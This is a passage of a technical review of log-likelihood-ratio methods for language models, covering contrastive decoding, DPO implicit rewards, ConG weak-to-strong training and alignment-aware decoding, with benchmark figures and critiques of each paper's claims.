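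A better reply to these objections is that Lin and Razin and their colleagues compare implicit rewards with explicit reward models. They do not show that a ratio with another denominator would do better, which the strict view says there is no reason to expect. Razin and colleagues also trained implicit rewards without a reference, and found that subtracting the reference's log-probability does not explain the gap between implicit and explicit rewards. The weakness of implicit rewards seems to come from using token probabilities as a score, which every log-likelihood ratio does. But their analysis concerns training on preference pairs, so it may not extend to a ratio between two base models.

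Some researchers had suspected that implicit rewards do poorly because the same network must both judge good answers and be able to produce them. Razin and colleagues found evidence against this by training a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new examples, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, yet the language model behind it could not generate a single valid route. An implicit reward can therefore work even when the model gives good answers a low probability, so long as tuning raised that probability relative to the probability of bad ones.

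The most favourable result for the defence comes from changing the subject between training and testing. After training on UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues' implicit rewards averaged 72.0% on mathematics and code, while their explicit models averaged 62.1%. Lin and colleagues did not find this advantage consistently. They also trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the Reasoning section of RewardBench, which covers the same two subjects, but their explicit version of Gemma-2B scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. When they trained on votes from Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%.

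## The view that a larger model minus a smaller one measures text quality

Li and colleagues proposed contrastive decoding in 2022, before DPO existed, and justified it in terms of model errors rather than rewards. Small language models produce repetitive, off-topic and contradictory text more often than large ones. Text that is much more probable under a large model than under a small one should therefore contain fewer of these faults. If so, the difference in log-probability measures quality without any training or labels.

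The method is meant to fix two opposite problems. A decoder that always looks for the most likely continuation tends to get stuck in loops, while one that samples at random eventually draws an unlucky token and drifts off topic. Li and colleagues' figures support their premise better for repetition than for drift. When GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, always wrote its most likely text, 71% of its four-token sequences were repeats, against 40% for the much larger GPT-3 Davinci. But sampled text from the two models scored almost the same on an automatic measure of coherence, at 0.56 and 0.57.

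### The objective and its constraint

The quantity to maximise is the capability contrast, expert minus amateur. It fails when used alone because small models also get a lot right, including most grammar and plenty of common knowledge. Li and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the token "NetMessage" made no sense in context, and the expert gave it a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹. The amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, tens of thousands of times less, so "NetMessage" had the highest contrast of any token, at 10.6. In the second, the tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "#orn". After "unic", both models gave "#orn" a probability near 0.99, so its contrast was only 6 × 10⁻⁴, lower than that of many bad continuations.

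The plausibility constraint deals with both cases. It admits a token only if

expert probability of the token ≥ α × expert probability of the likeliest token

with α set to 0.1 throughout the paper. A token that passes gets the score log(expert / amateur), and any other token gets minus infinity. "NetMessage" has nowhere near a tenth of the top token's probability, so it drops out. After "unic", all the other tokens share about 0.01 between them and none can reach the threshold of 0.099, so "#orn" is the only candidate left and its low contrast doesn't matter. The same thing happens whenever the expert gives one token more than about 91%.

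The contrast matters when the expert is less certain. In a passage about someone's birth, the expert gave high probability to repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", and only 0.1 to the correct "1961". The contrast strongly favoured "1961", which passed the constraint because the threshold is a tenth of the top probability and so can't exceed 0.1.

Li and colleagues look for a high-scoring continuation by adding up the token scores and running a beam search that keeps the five best partial texts at each step. When they removed the constraint, the score on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Using the ratio to rank finished answers involves no such constraint unless someone adds one, so a single odd token can contribute ten points to an answer's score.

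Li and colleagues also offer an interpretation from the study of conversation. A good speaker says things that are true and relevant but that the listener could not have predicted. The expert stands in for the speaker and the amateur for a less informed listener. There is a more exact reading as well. If a coin toss decides which model writes a text, the probability that the expert wrote it is

1 / (1 + exp(−log-likelihood ratio))

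The contrast therefore favours text that is most recognisably the expert's. That text is also the best only if the two models differ mostly in quality.

### What the human judges preferred

Li and colleagues took the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and generated 256 more tokens for each. They paired GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small, which has about 100 million parameters, and OPT-13B with OPT-125M, both open models from Meta. Crowd workers compared the results with text that the larger models produced by two sampling methods. The first, nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens that together hold a given share of the probability, here 95%. The second, typical decoding, is known for varied wording.

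When judging coherence, meaning whether the text stayed on the prompt's topic, the workers chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling and 6.4 times as often as typical decoding. For fluency, they chose it 1.4 and 3.5 times as often. On stories by GPT-2 XL, however, they chose nucleus sampling for fluency 49% of the time and contrastive decoding 40%. Some later human judgments, discussed below, were also unfavorable to contrastive decoding. These models are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

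The size gap may not explain all of the gain in coherence. The expert saw the whole prompt, but the amateur saw only its last token, so the subtraction also favored text that depended on the prompt. When the GPT-2 amateur saw the whole prompt too, the automatic coherence score fell from 0.69 to 0.63 on news and from 0.64 to 0.53 on stories. Nucleus sampling scored 0.60 and 0.46, so by these figures more than half of the gain over nucleus sampling came from hiding the prompt. However, the paper prints identical figures for a different ablation, so there may be an error. Human judges also saw little difference, finding the version with the hidden prompt more coherent 42.4% of the time and the other version 40.4%.

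The effect on repetition is much clearer. When OPT-13B continued Wikipedia articles by choosing its most likely token at each step, the output had a diversity score, which falls as phrases repeat, of 0.03. With contrastive decoding, the score was 0.91. Li and colleagues also scored finished texts directly, which is closer to how researchers later used ratios to label answers. The table gives averages per token on the Wikipedia data.

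| Text | Expert's log-probability | Expert minus amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive machine text | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Human-written text | −3.20 | 0.62 |
| Sampled machine text | −2.93 | 0.59 |

The expert alone ranks the repetitive text first by a wide margin, while the contrast ranks it last. The contrast also ranks human writing above sampled text, but only by 0.03. So the contrast easily detects repetition, but the evidence that it detects finer differences in quality is weak.

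### Which amateur to subtract

Li and colleagues tried many combinations of model sizes within the GPT-2 and OPT families. Contrasting a model with itself produced highly repetitive text, and using an expert smaller than the amateur worked less well than using a larger one. The largest model minus the smallest gave the best results.

A weaker amateur does not always give better results, however. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that such a model makes mistakes the expert would never make, so subtracting them removes nothing useful. The method also failed at summarisation, where the small model's most likely outputs were already good. Subtracting a small summarisation model lowered scores on the standard measure of overlap with reference summaries.

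### Gains and losses on reasoning tasks

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the method on questions with right answers. Their score for a token is

(1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

with the same constraint as before. Setting β to zero gives the expert alone, and a very large β gives the original ratio. They mostly used β = 0.5, so the ratio acts as a correction to the expert's own scores. They excluded the setting that gives both models equal weight because it did worse.

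Both models were untuned. The expert was usually LLaMA-65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same architecture and training data. The percentages in the table are for this pair at β = 0.5.

| Task | Expert alone | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.1 | 59.5 |
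| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Bare arithmetic | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.2 | 69.9 |

The gains on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge are especially relevant because the models generated no text on those tasks. O'Brien and Lewis used the models to score the answer options, corrected for length, and took the option with the highest score. A capability contrast can thus improve the ranking of finished answers, at least when one is correct and the others are not. But with the same procedure, the contrast gave no gain on MMLU and lowered the OpenBookQA score by more than two points.

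Contrastive decoding lowered CommonsenseQA scores more when the expert was smaller. With the 30-billion-parameter expert, for example, the score fell from 66.4% to 62.8%. TriviaQA's answer key rejects many correct answers, but contrastive decoding was still about two points behind when O'Brien and Lewis estimated the scores with those answers counted as correct.

The contrast seems to have helped with reasoning steps more than with facts or arithmetic. In 100 word problems that O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand, it raised arithmetic errors from 4 to 8 but lowered missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. Those differences are too small to prove much. Better evidence is that contrastive decoding gave no consistent improvement on GSM8K when the examples in the prompt didn't show their reasoning, and that it reduced copying from the question across 26,000 sampled solutions.

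The choice of amateur again affected the results. Using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the amateur lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9%, while using a checkpoint of the same model taken after a tenth of its training raised the score to 57.0%. The amateur's skill therefore matters, not just its parameter count. Too strong a subtraction also lowered the score. At β = 1, LLaMA-65B solved only 44.6% of the problems, well below its score without an amateur.

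### Newer models and other things to subtract

O'Brien and Lewis left tests of larger, tuned models to future work. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still cites their 2023 experiment as evidence that contrastive decoding improves reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis's own tests on tuned models showed smaller gains. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models improved by at most one percentage point on GSM8K, from 16.4% to 17.4%.

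*Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports a similar gain for a version of Llama 2 7B tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Subtracting a smaller amateur raised its GSM8K accuracy from 27.06% to 28.43%. A stronger amateur worked better, contrary to the pattern in untuned models. The paper explains that a tuned expert needs fine corrections rather than a stark contrast.

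On more recent pairs, the two models mostly agree. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran contrastive decoding with instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and with Qwen3 models of 8 billion and 1.7 billion. They measured how far the two models' log-probabilities differed on the token that contrastive decoding ranked first. The difference was below 1.0 at 81.1% of positions, so neither model gave that token more than about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. This figure also includes a pair that differs in tuning instead of size. They aimed to make the method faster, and the figure doesn't measure text quality, but it suggests that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the method's effect.

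*Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) argues that one amateur model can't represent every way text goes wrong, and reports better fluency and coherence from using several. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes the contrast as the expert's "net expertise", but lists as limitations the overhead of running two models and the need for a large capability gap between them. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) subtracts a model's pre-trained version from its tuned version instead of a smaller model from a larger one, which makes the ratio an alignment contrast.

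Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, contrast a small model with itself. They run Qwen3-0.6B once with an instruction to be brief and once with one to double-check everything, then add the difference to the logits of Qwen3-32B. This shortened the large model's reasoning by 31% across seven benchmarks, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which they treat as unchanged. The two instructions set the direction of the contrast, so the method does not have to assume that the large model shares the small model's faults.

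### Extrapolating to a larger model

In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) propose that contrastive decoding estimates what a much larger model would predict. The view that it subtracts the small model's mistakes doesn't explain why it helps with word problems and hurts with trivia.

Suppose that a token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. Between the amateur and the expert, the logit changes by (expert − amateur). Continuing along the line for β times that distance gives

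expert + β × (expert − amateur) = (1 + β) × expert − β × amateur

which is O'Brien and Lewis's score. The size of the hypothetical model at that point is

expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^β

For a 65.2-billion expert, a 1.5-billion amateur and β = 0.5, this comes to about 430 billion parameters.

Chang and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the amateur's temperature T, which divides the amateur's logits before the subtraction. Up to an overall scale, the two forms match when β = 1/(T − 1), and the theorem applies only when T is above 1. Li and colleagues used temperatures of 1.0 and 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover their original experiments. At T = 1 the score is expert minus amateur, which is the slope of the line, not a prediction for a model of any finite size. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't explain why low temperatures help with some creative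 writing.

Where it applies, the account explains several earlier findings. A wide gap in size helps because it gives a longer stretch of line from which to extrapolate. Models from the same family work well because they have similar training data and differ mainly in size. If the amateur had been trained on different data and mentioned one politician too often, the subtraction would push the output towards that politician's rivals, regardless of the facts. The best strength for the subtraction varies between tasks because the straight line fits some tasks better than others.

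It also predicts a failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to bees. Even a tiny model gives "Bees" a high logit, so that logit has little room to rise with model size. "Invertebrates" is a rarer answer that gets a high logit only from the expert, so its logit rises steeply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Bees" goes from 8 under the amateur to 9 under the expert, while "Invertebrates" goes from 1 to 7. At β = 0.5, "Bees" scores 9.5 and "Invertebrates" scores 10. The worse answer therefore wins, and it passes the plausibility constraint because the expert gives it about 14% of the probability of "Bees".

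Chang and colleagues tested Pythia models, an open family released in many sizes, on QASC, a set of science questions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the right answer gets more probability. With only the question in the prompt, contrastive decoding lowered the 6.9-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 8.127 to 7.741. Adding the relevant facts to the prompt made the questions easier, and contrastive decoding then lowered perplexity only from 5.702 to 5.693, as one would expect from obvious blindness.

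They then replaced the straight line with a curve, fitted to the probabilities from models of several sizes, that levels off as size increases. To reduce computation, they trained the amateur so that the usual subtraction would reproduce this curve. Perplexity fell to 5.020 on the questions with facts, where the straight line should go wrong. On the questions alone it was 7.766, slightly worse than with ordinary contrastive decoding.

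Some of the losses that O'Brien and Lewis found may come from using one strength for every task. Chang and colleagues chose the best temperature for each task, and contrastive decoding then raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 65.8% to 67.1%. However, Chang and colleagues left out questions whose correct answer was not among the expert's top 20 tokens, so their result is not directly comparable with O'Brien and Lewis's.

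### When the models' errors cancel

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, go back to the idea of shared mistakes and make it precise. They imagine an optimal model and define a real model's error as the difference between its logit for a token and the optimal model's. If L is the weight on the contrast, the error that remains after contrastive decoding is

(1 + L) × strong model's error − L × weak model's error

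Suppose that both errors average zero, that the weak model's are typically k times as large, and that the correlation between them is c. Tao and colleagues work out the cases of perfect correlation and full independence. The usual rule for the variance of a difference covers everything in between. Relative to the strong model alone, the variance of the error is

(1 + L)² + (Lk)² − 2L(1 + L)ck

A value below 1 means the subtraction brings the logits closer to the optimum. The table uses L = 0.5 and k = 2.

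| Correlation of errors (c) | Relative variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 3.25 |

Weighting the strong model by 1.5 makes its errors larger, so the subtraction reduces noise only if the weak model's errors cancel more than that increase. They do when the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5, the models still make broadly similar mistakes, but subtracting the weak model adds more noise than it removes. The subtraction therefore needs a weak model whose errors are larger than the strong model's but closely correlated with them.

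The formula also shows why the amateur can be either too good or too bad. If the two models' errors are the same size (k = 1), the variance is at least 1 whatever their correlation. With L = 0.5 and perfectly correlated errors, the subtraction stops helping once k reaches 5. This is consistent with the harm from LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter amateur and from the trigram model, but it is only suggestive because those experiments didn't measure k or c.

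Tao and colleagues' experiments contrast stages of fine-tuning rather than model sizes. They tuned four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on Chinese law, mathematics and logic questions for two passes through the data, then subtracted the checkpoint saved after the first pass from the final one. Accuracy rose for all four models on law and logic. In mathematics it rose from 48.45% to 53.13% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 57.12% to 58.62% for Qwen2 7B, but fell slightly for the other two, from 27.28% to 26.88% and from 39.48% to 39.23%.

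Tao and colleagues also built a stronger model by moving the weights further in the direction of training, and tried subtracting each of three weaker models from it. The final checkpoint, which was the closest to the stronger model, worked best. The model from before fine-tuning was the furthest away, and subtracting it often left accuracy below that of the ordinary tuned model. They conclude that having two models with similar errors matters more than a large gap in skill, at least when training data are scarce. Li and colleagues and O'Brien and Lewis found that a larger gap helps, but their models were trained on plenty of data, which Tao and colleagues argue kept the errors similar across sizes.

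In both accounts, the subtraction is meant to approximate a better predictor of text. For Chang and colleagues, this is a larger model from the same family, and for Tao and colleagues, it is a model trained on far more data. The data in Tao and colleagues' experiments were worked answers to exam questions, so predicting the text better also meant answering better. Base models learn from whatever people have written, including internet arguments, where a perfect predictor would often follow one insult with another. Better prediction is therefore less closely tied to text quality in these models.

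## The view that the two ratios are one method

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Jiang, Fang and colleagues claim that contrastive decoding and the implicit reward have the same structure. They call this the "CD–Implicit Reward Equivalence" and infer that contrastive decoding produces answers that approximately maximise the implicit reward. If the two ratios are one method, what researchers have learned about one should carry over to the other. The algebra mostly holds, but it holds for any two models, and the experiments test only one of the two kinds of ratio.

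### The two formulas

The original contrastive decoding score for a candidate token, which *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (2023) sets out next to its later variant, is

log expert(token) − log amateur(token)

for tokens that pass the plausibility constraint, and minus infinity for the rest. The implicit reward of a whole answer is

β × sum over its tokens of [log tuned(token) − log reference(token)]

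The expression in brackets is the first formula with different models in it. The factor β multiplies every answer's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. If the expert is a tuned model and the amateur is its reference, the decoder favours the plausible tokens that add most to the implicit reward.

Jiang and colleagues use a slightly more general decoder, which mixes the ratio with the tuned model's own log-probability:

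(1 − α) × log(tuned / reference) + α × log tuned

This simplifies to

log tuned − (1 − α) × log reference

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the score is the pure ratio. At α = 1 the reference drops out, which leaves ordinary decoding from the tuned model. A smaller α therefore means more contrast, which is easy to get wrong because the paper calls α the "contrastive coefficient". (Li and colleagues used the same letter for the threshold in the plausibility constraint. That threshold is again 0.1 here.)

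Dividing O'Brien and Lewis's score by a constant gives it the same form and leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. Their usual strength of 0.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.67. Jiang and colleagues chose an α of 0.5 for their small Qwen model and 0.4 for their small Llama model, which correspond to strengths of 1 and 1.5. At a strength of 1, LLaMA-65B solved fewer word problems than it did with no amateur. Although the tasks are different, a shared formula does not justify carrying a setting over from one pair of models to another.

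### What the match proves

The paper's appendix contains an attempted proof that sampling from this score gives a higher implicit reward, on average, than sampling from the tuned model. The proof mistakenly multiplies the exponential of the weighted ratio by the tuned model's probability, while the decoder uses that probability raised to the power α.

With the correct exponent, the result can fail. Suppose the reference model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the tuned model gives them 69% and 31%. The first token has the higher ratio because tuning made it more likely. At α = 0.5, however, the decoder gives the first token only 65%, so the subtraction undoes part of the tuning's effect.

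The slip matters less for the experiments, because Jiang and colleagues always took the top-scoring token instead of sampling. For a given partial answer, lowering α then never selects a token with a lower ratio. But each choice changes the options that follow, so the finished answer may not have the highest total. The match therefore supports the modest conclusion that this kind of decoder approximately maximises whatever ratio it uses.

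The ratio can also come from a single model. *MACD* (2026) describes running one model twice, once on a video and once on the same video with some objects and frames masked. It then applies O'Brien and Lewis's formula, with a plausibility constraint, to the two sets of logits. A high contrast means that a token depends on the masked material, and it doesn't reflect any difference in model size or tuning.

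There is, however, a deeper resemblance than the notation. Chang and colleagues interpret the size contrast as an estimate of what a much larger model would predict, and a similar interpretation works for tuning. Suppose that the tuned model is exactly the optimum in the derivation of the implicit reward, where r is the reward and β is the price of moving away from the reference. Substituting that optimum into Jiang and colleagues' score gives, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt,

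α × log reference + r/β

Dividing by α gives log reference + r/(αβ), which is, up to a constant, the log-probability of the optimum under the smaller penalty αβ. With α at 0.5, the decoder approximates a model tuned with half the penalty for departing from the reference. The equivalence is exact only for whole answers, not for token-by-token choices. Both subtractions therefore extrapolate, one towards a larger model and the other towards heavier tuning. Heavier tuning magnifies whatever the model learned from the preference labels, including any mistakes in them.

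### Training a larger model on the answers

In a method called ConG, Jiang and colleagues use their decoder to train a larger model with help from a smaller one, a setting known as weak-to-strong generalization. They take a small instruction-tuned model, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, tune it further with DPO, and contrast the result with the original. The decoder writes one answer to each prompt, and the larger model learns to imitate these answers through SFT. The larger model then writes its own answer to each prompt, and a round of DPO treats the decoder's answer as chosen and the larger model's as rejected.

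The table shows the average of four win rates, two from ArenaHard and two from the second version of AlpacaEval, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| SFT on the small model's answers from before its DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| SFT on the small model's ordinary answers after its DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
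| SFT on contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| SFT on contrastive answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, where the larger model learned from the same small model. Ordinary answers raised its score by less than a point, while contrastive answers raised it by 12.8 points for Qwen and 10.2 for Llama. Unless the two sets of answers differed in some other way, such as the repetition penalty that Jiang and colleagues used with the contrast, the subtraction produced nearly all of the gain from SFT.

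The gains don't depend on one judge. With GPT-5 as the judge, the averages rose from 30.0 to 47.3 for Qwen and from 21.2 to 36.6 for Llama. In a partial human evaluation, they rose from 38.3 to 55.2 and from 29.4 to 44.1.

The larger model learns from finished text, so it doesn't need to share a tokenizer with the small pair. The average was 51.7 when the small Llama pair taught the larger Qwen model, and 42.8 when the small Qwen pair taught the larger Llama model. Both are close to the results when the small pair and the larger model come from the same family.

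Jiang and colleagues present ConG as a method that needs no human feedback or explicit reward model, and the larger model's training uses neither directly. But in their standard DPO procedure, the reward model ArmoRM scores five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst become the training pair. If they tuned the small models this way, which seems likely, ArmoRM's scores indirectly influence the larger model's training through the small models' ratio.

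### How reward varies with alpha

Jiang and colleagues also varied α in the two small models and measured the implicit and explicit rewards of the answers. The implicit reward fell steadily as α rose, as expected, since a higher α weakens the contrast. The explicit reward stayed fairly high for α from 0 to 0.5 and then dropped sharply. In direct comparisons, answers written with α at 0.5 or below beat those written with α at 0.6 or above. Answer length hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the difference.

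One sentence in the paper's discussion wrongly attributes the poor results at large α to overemphasis on the contrastive term. The poor results came from too little contrast, since the paper's formula gives that term almost no weight when α is large.

Too much contrast did not help either. The implicit reward was highest when α was 0, but the larger models improved most when α was between 0.3 and 0.5, so the answers with the highest ratio were not the best training data.

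### Which gap ConG tests

The two models in ConG's ratio have the same size and pre-training, and differ only in that one went through an additional round of DPO. So the results are good evidence for an alignment contrast but no evidence about a size contrast.

This reading fits the results on seven other tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the fully trained larger models stayed within one point of their original scores. ConG apparently changed how the models answered much more than it changed what they knew. In one published example, the original Qwen model named the wrong ingredient for Kevlar and the trained model named the right one, but the test scores suggest that such corrections were not typical.

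The paper also describes contrastive decoding as a way to remove noise. This idea comes from work on size contrasts, where the amateur makes more mistakes than the expert. But a model probably makes much the same factual errors before and after DPO, and under Tao and colleagues' formula, the subtraction cannot reduce errors that are equally large in both models. If ConG's answers are less noisy, that is probably because of what the small model learned from DPO.

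Jiang and colleagues also report that the larger student model gains more from a teacher closer to it in capability. A 7-billion-parameter teacher improves a 7-billion-parameter student more than a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher does. The capability gap here is between teacher and student, not between the two models in the ratio, so the finding is not a reason to choose a particular amateur for contrastive decoding. It is also hard to interpret, because a teacher closer to the student in size is usually better in other respects too.

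### Alignment-Aware Decoding

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) uses the pure ratio of a DPO model to the SFT model it started from. At each step, the decoder takes the token with the highest ratio among those that pass the usual plausibility constraint, so it is Jiang and colleagues' decoder with α at zero. It generates better answers without further training and takes about as much compute as running two models.

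Berdoz and colleagues also explain why the ratio of a single token should say anything about the quality of a whole answer. If the tuned model is the optimum for some reward, then for each token

log(tuned / reference) = [immediate reward + V(after) − V(before)] / β

V measures how well answers that begin in a given way tend to turn out. The immediate reward is usually zero until the answer ends, so a token has a high ratio when it raises V. Summing the ratios over the whole answer cancels every V term except the first, which depends only on the prompt. For a size contrast, the same equation holds only for an artificial reward, the one that would have turned the small model into the large one.

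They tested the decoder on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and on six preference datasets. In most cases they tuned the models on a tenth of the training data and scored the answers with a reward model trained on all of it. The decoder earned the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the DPO model's greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, in 60% to 99% of comparisons.

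These figures mainly show agreement with reward models, some of which were trained on the same labels as the DPO model. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on the Skywork dataset, the reward model scored the new decoder's output above ordinary greedy output 72% of the time, but human raters preferred it only 58.7% of the time. The 502 human judgements were split among comparisons with four rival methods, so this lead is only just distinguishable from an even split. The raters preferred the new decoder by wider margins over the other three methods.

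The OLMo 2 models provide a more independent test, because their developers had already tuned them on a large mixture of preferences. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the decoder beat greedy output 71.5% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter model. It beat emulated fine-tuning less often, at 58.1% and 55.8%. Emulated fine-tuning, from Mitchell and colleagues, reweights the SFT model's probabilities by the ratio instead of choosing the highest ratio.

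The advantage also shrank when Berdoz and colleagues used DPO to update all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added weights. In 4 of 12 such combinations, another method achieved a higher reward. They explain that full tuning lets the DPO model learn more of the preference signal, which leaves less for the decoder to recover.

### Improbable tokens and harder search

The pure ratio fails on improbable tokens in an alignment contrast just as it does in a size contrast. For the alignment contrast, Berdoz and colleagues add that tuning with DPO has an unreliable effect on rare tokens because it uses relatively little data. Like Jiang and colleagues, they address the problem with the plausibility constraint from Li and colleagues.

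The plausibility constraint works only if the numerator model assigns sensible probabilities. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example in which DPO minimises its loss but ends with a probability of 10% for the chosen answer, 0% for the rejected answer and 90% for a third answer. The DPO loss compares only the chosen and rejected answers, so once the rejected answer's probability is zero, the loss can't get any lower, however the model distributes the remaining probability. The third answer passes any plausibility constraint, even if no annotator preferred it.

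As with α in ConG, getting closer to the maximum of the ratio did not reliably give better answers. Berdoz and colleagues tried a more thorough search, beam search, which Li and colleagues had used for the size contrast. The reward model's scores fell rapidly as the search kept more partial answers. Berdoz and colleagues prevented this by ignoring the ratio wherever the model was nearly certain of the next token.

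### Changing only the denominator

Berdoz and colleagues also kept their 8-billion-parameter DPO model as the numerator and replaced its own SFT model in the denominator with Meta's smaller instruction-tuned Llama models. The table gives the average reward on three datasets. The first row is for the DPO model's greedy output, with nothing subtracted.

| Denominator | Argilla | Skywork | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
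| None | 2.55 | 13.64 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 2.46 | 10.88 | 2.51 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 2.79 | 13.08 | 2.65 |
| Own SFT model | 5.90 | 19.27 | 3.70 |

Subtracting a smaller model helped a little in three cases and hurt in the other three. Subtracting the model's own SFT version helped a lot every time. If the method worked because of the shared formula, the choice of which model to subtract would not matter this much.

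The test is a mixed contrast, because Meta's models differed from the 8-billion-parameter model in tuning as well as size. Isolating size would require giving a 1-billion-parameter model the same SFT and DPO as the numerator model and subtracting its log-likelihood. The formula also doesn't show which tuned models will work. Berdoz and colleagues had mixed results with models tuned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. They attribute this to PPO's direct use of an explicit reward model, which they say does not preserve the gap between the tuned model and its SFT version. But the derivation of the implicit reward applies to PPO with a KL penalty as well as to DPO.

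## The view that any wide gap in preference scores is enough

Berdoz and colleagues found that the best model to subtract from a DPO model was the SFT model it started from. Xu and colleagues tried many more pairs and concluded that the two models need not be a DPO model and its reference, as long as they belong to the same family and the numerator model is much better aligned with human preferences. They call this the "Strong-over-Weak Hypothesis" and predict that the ratio will label answers more accurately as the gap in alignment widens.

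"Strong" here means better aligned, not larger. The strong model is supposed to do better on every dimension of human preference, such as safety, correctness and relevance. Xu and colleagues recommend using a base or SFT model, which has had no preference tuning, for the denominator and a model that scores well on benchmarks such as ArenaHard for the numerator. *CDR* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, describes DPO's implicit reward as a special case of this ratio, and not the best one.

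The method is attractive because anyone can download two models and label answers without paying annotators or training a reward model. But the best numerator models have usually had preference tuning, so the method reuses preference judgements that somebody has already paid for.

### The 221 pairs

Xu and colleagues collected ten models built on Llama-3-8B and eleven built on Mistral-7B. Each family contains the base model, an SFT model and several models tuned on preferences by different methods. They measured the gap in each pair as the difference in ArenaHard scores, and the quality of the ratio by its accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy was about 50% when the gap was near zero and rose as the gap widened.

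Five of the tuning methods don't use a reference model, so the theory behind DPO's implicit reward doesn't apply to them, as Xu and colleagues point out in the earlier version. Models tuned with these methods also gave useful ratios. This is less of a problem for the strict view than it seems, because by Mitchell and colleagues' argument, any tuned model can be read as optimal for some reward relative to the model it started from.

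The 221 pairs contain only 100 distinct comparisons, all among the same 21 models. The total is 10² + 11² because it includes every model paired with itself and every other pair in both orders. A model's ratio to itself is zero for every answer, so it can't rank anything. Reversing a pair only changes the sign of its ratio, so if SimPO over SFT ranks 75% of answers correctly, SFT over SimPO ranks 25% correctly.

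The reversed pairs also guarantee part of the pattern. Every pair with a gap of 10 points and an accuracy of 75% has a counterpart with a gap of −10 and an accuracy of 25%. A straight line fitted to these points must pass through 50% at a gap of zero, even if the gap is unrelated to accuracy. The result near zero is informative only for pairs of different models with similar ArenaHard scores.

A better test is to hold the numerator fixed and change the denominator. Xu and colleagues describe this for a numerator tuned with R-DPO, a variant of DPO that penalises length. The ratio was accurate when the denominator was the base model, the SFT model or one of four preference-tuned models with lower ArenaHard scores. Accuracy fell noticeably when the denominator was a stronger model. In the Mistral family, which includes all of these denominators, the R-DPO model scored 9.9 on ArenaHard and the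 best of the four weaker tuned models scored 7.5. A gap of 2.4 points was apparently enough for an accurate ratio, so the direction of the gap may matter more than its width.

Most of the other evidence has a simpler explanation, that the ratio isolates what the numerator learned from preference data. When the denominator was a base or SFT model, nearly any preference-tuned numerator gave an effective reward. These pairs have wide gaps, but only the numerator had preference tuning. In the Llama family, for example, the base model scored 0 on ArenaHard, the SFT model 3.3 and the preference-tuned models between 5.8 and 22.3. One can't tell from these pairs whether the ratio works because the gap is wide or because only the numerator had learned from preference data. The R-DPO comparisons favor the wide gap as the explanation, since the numerator and four of the denominators had all had preference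 tuning.

### Problems with the measure of the gap

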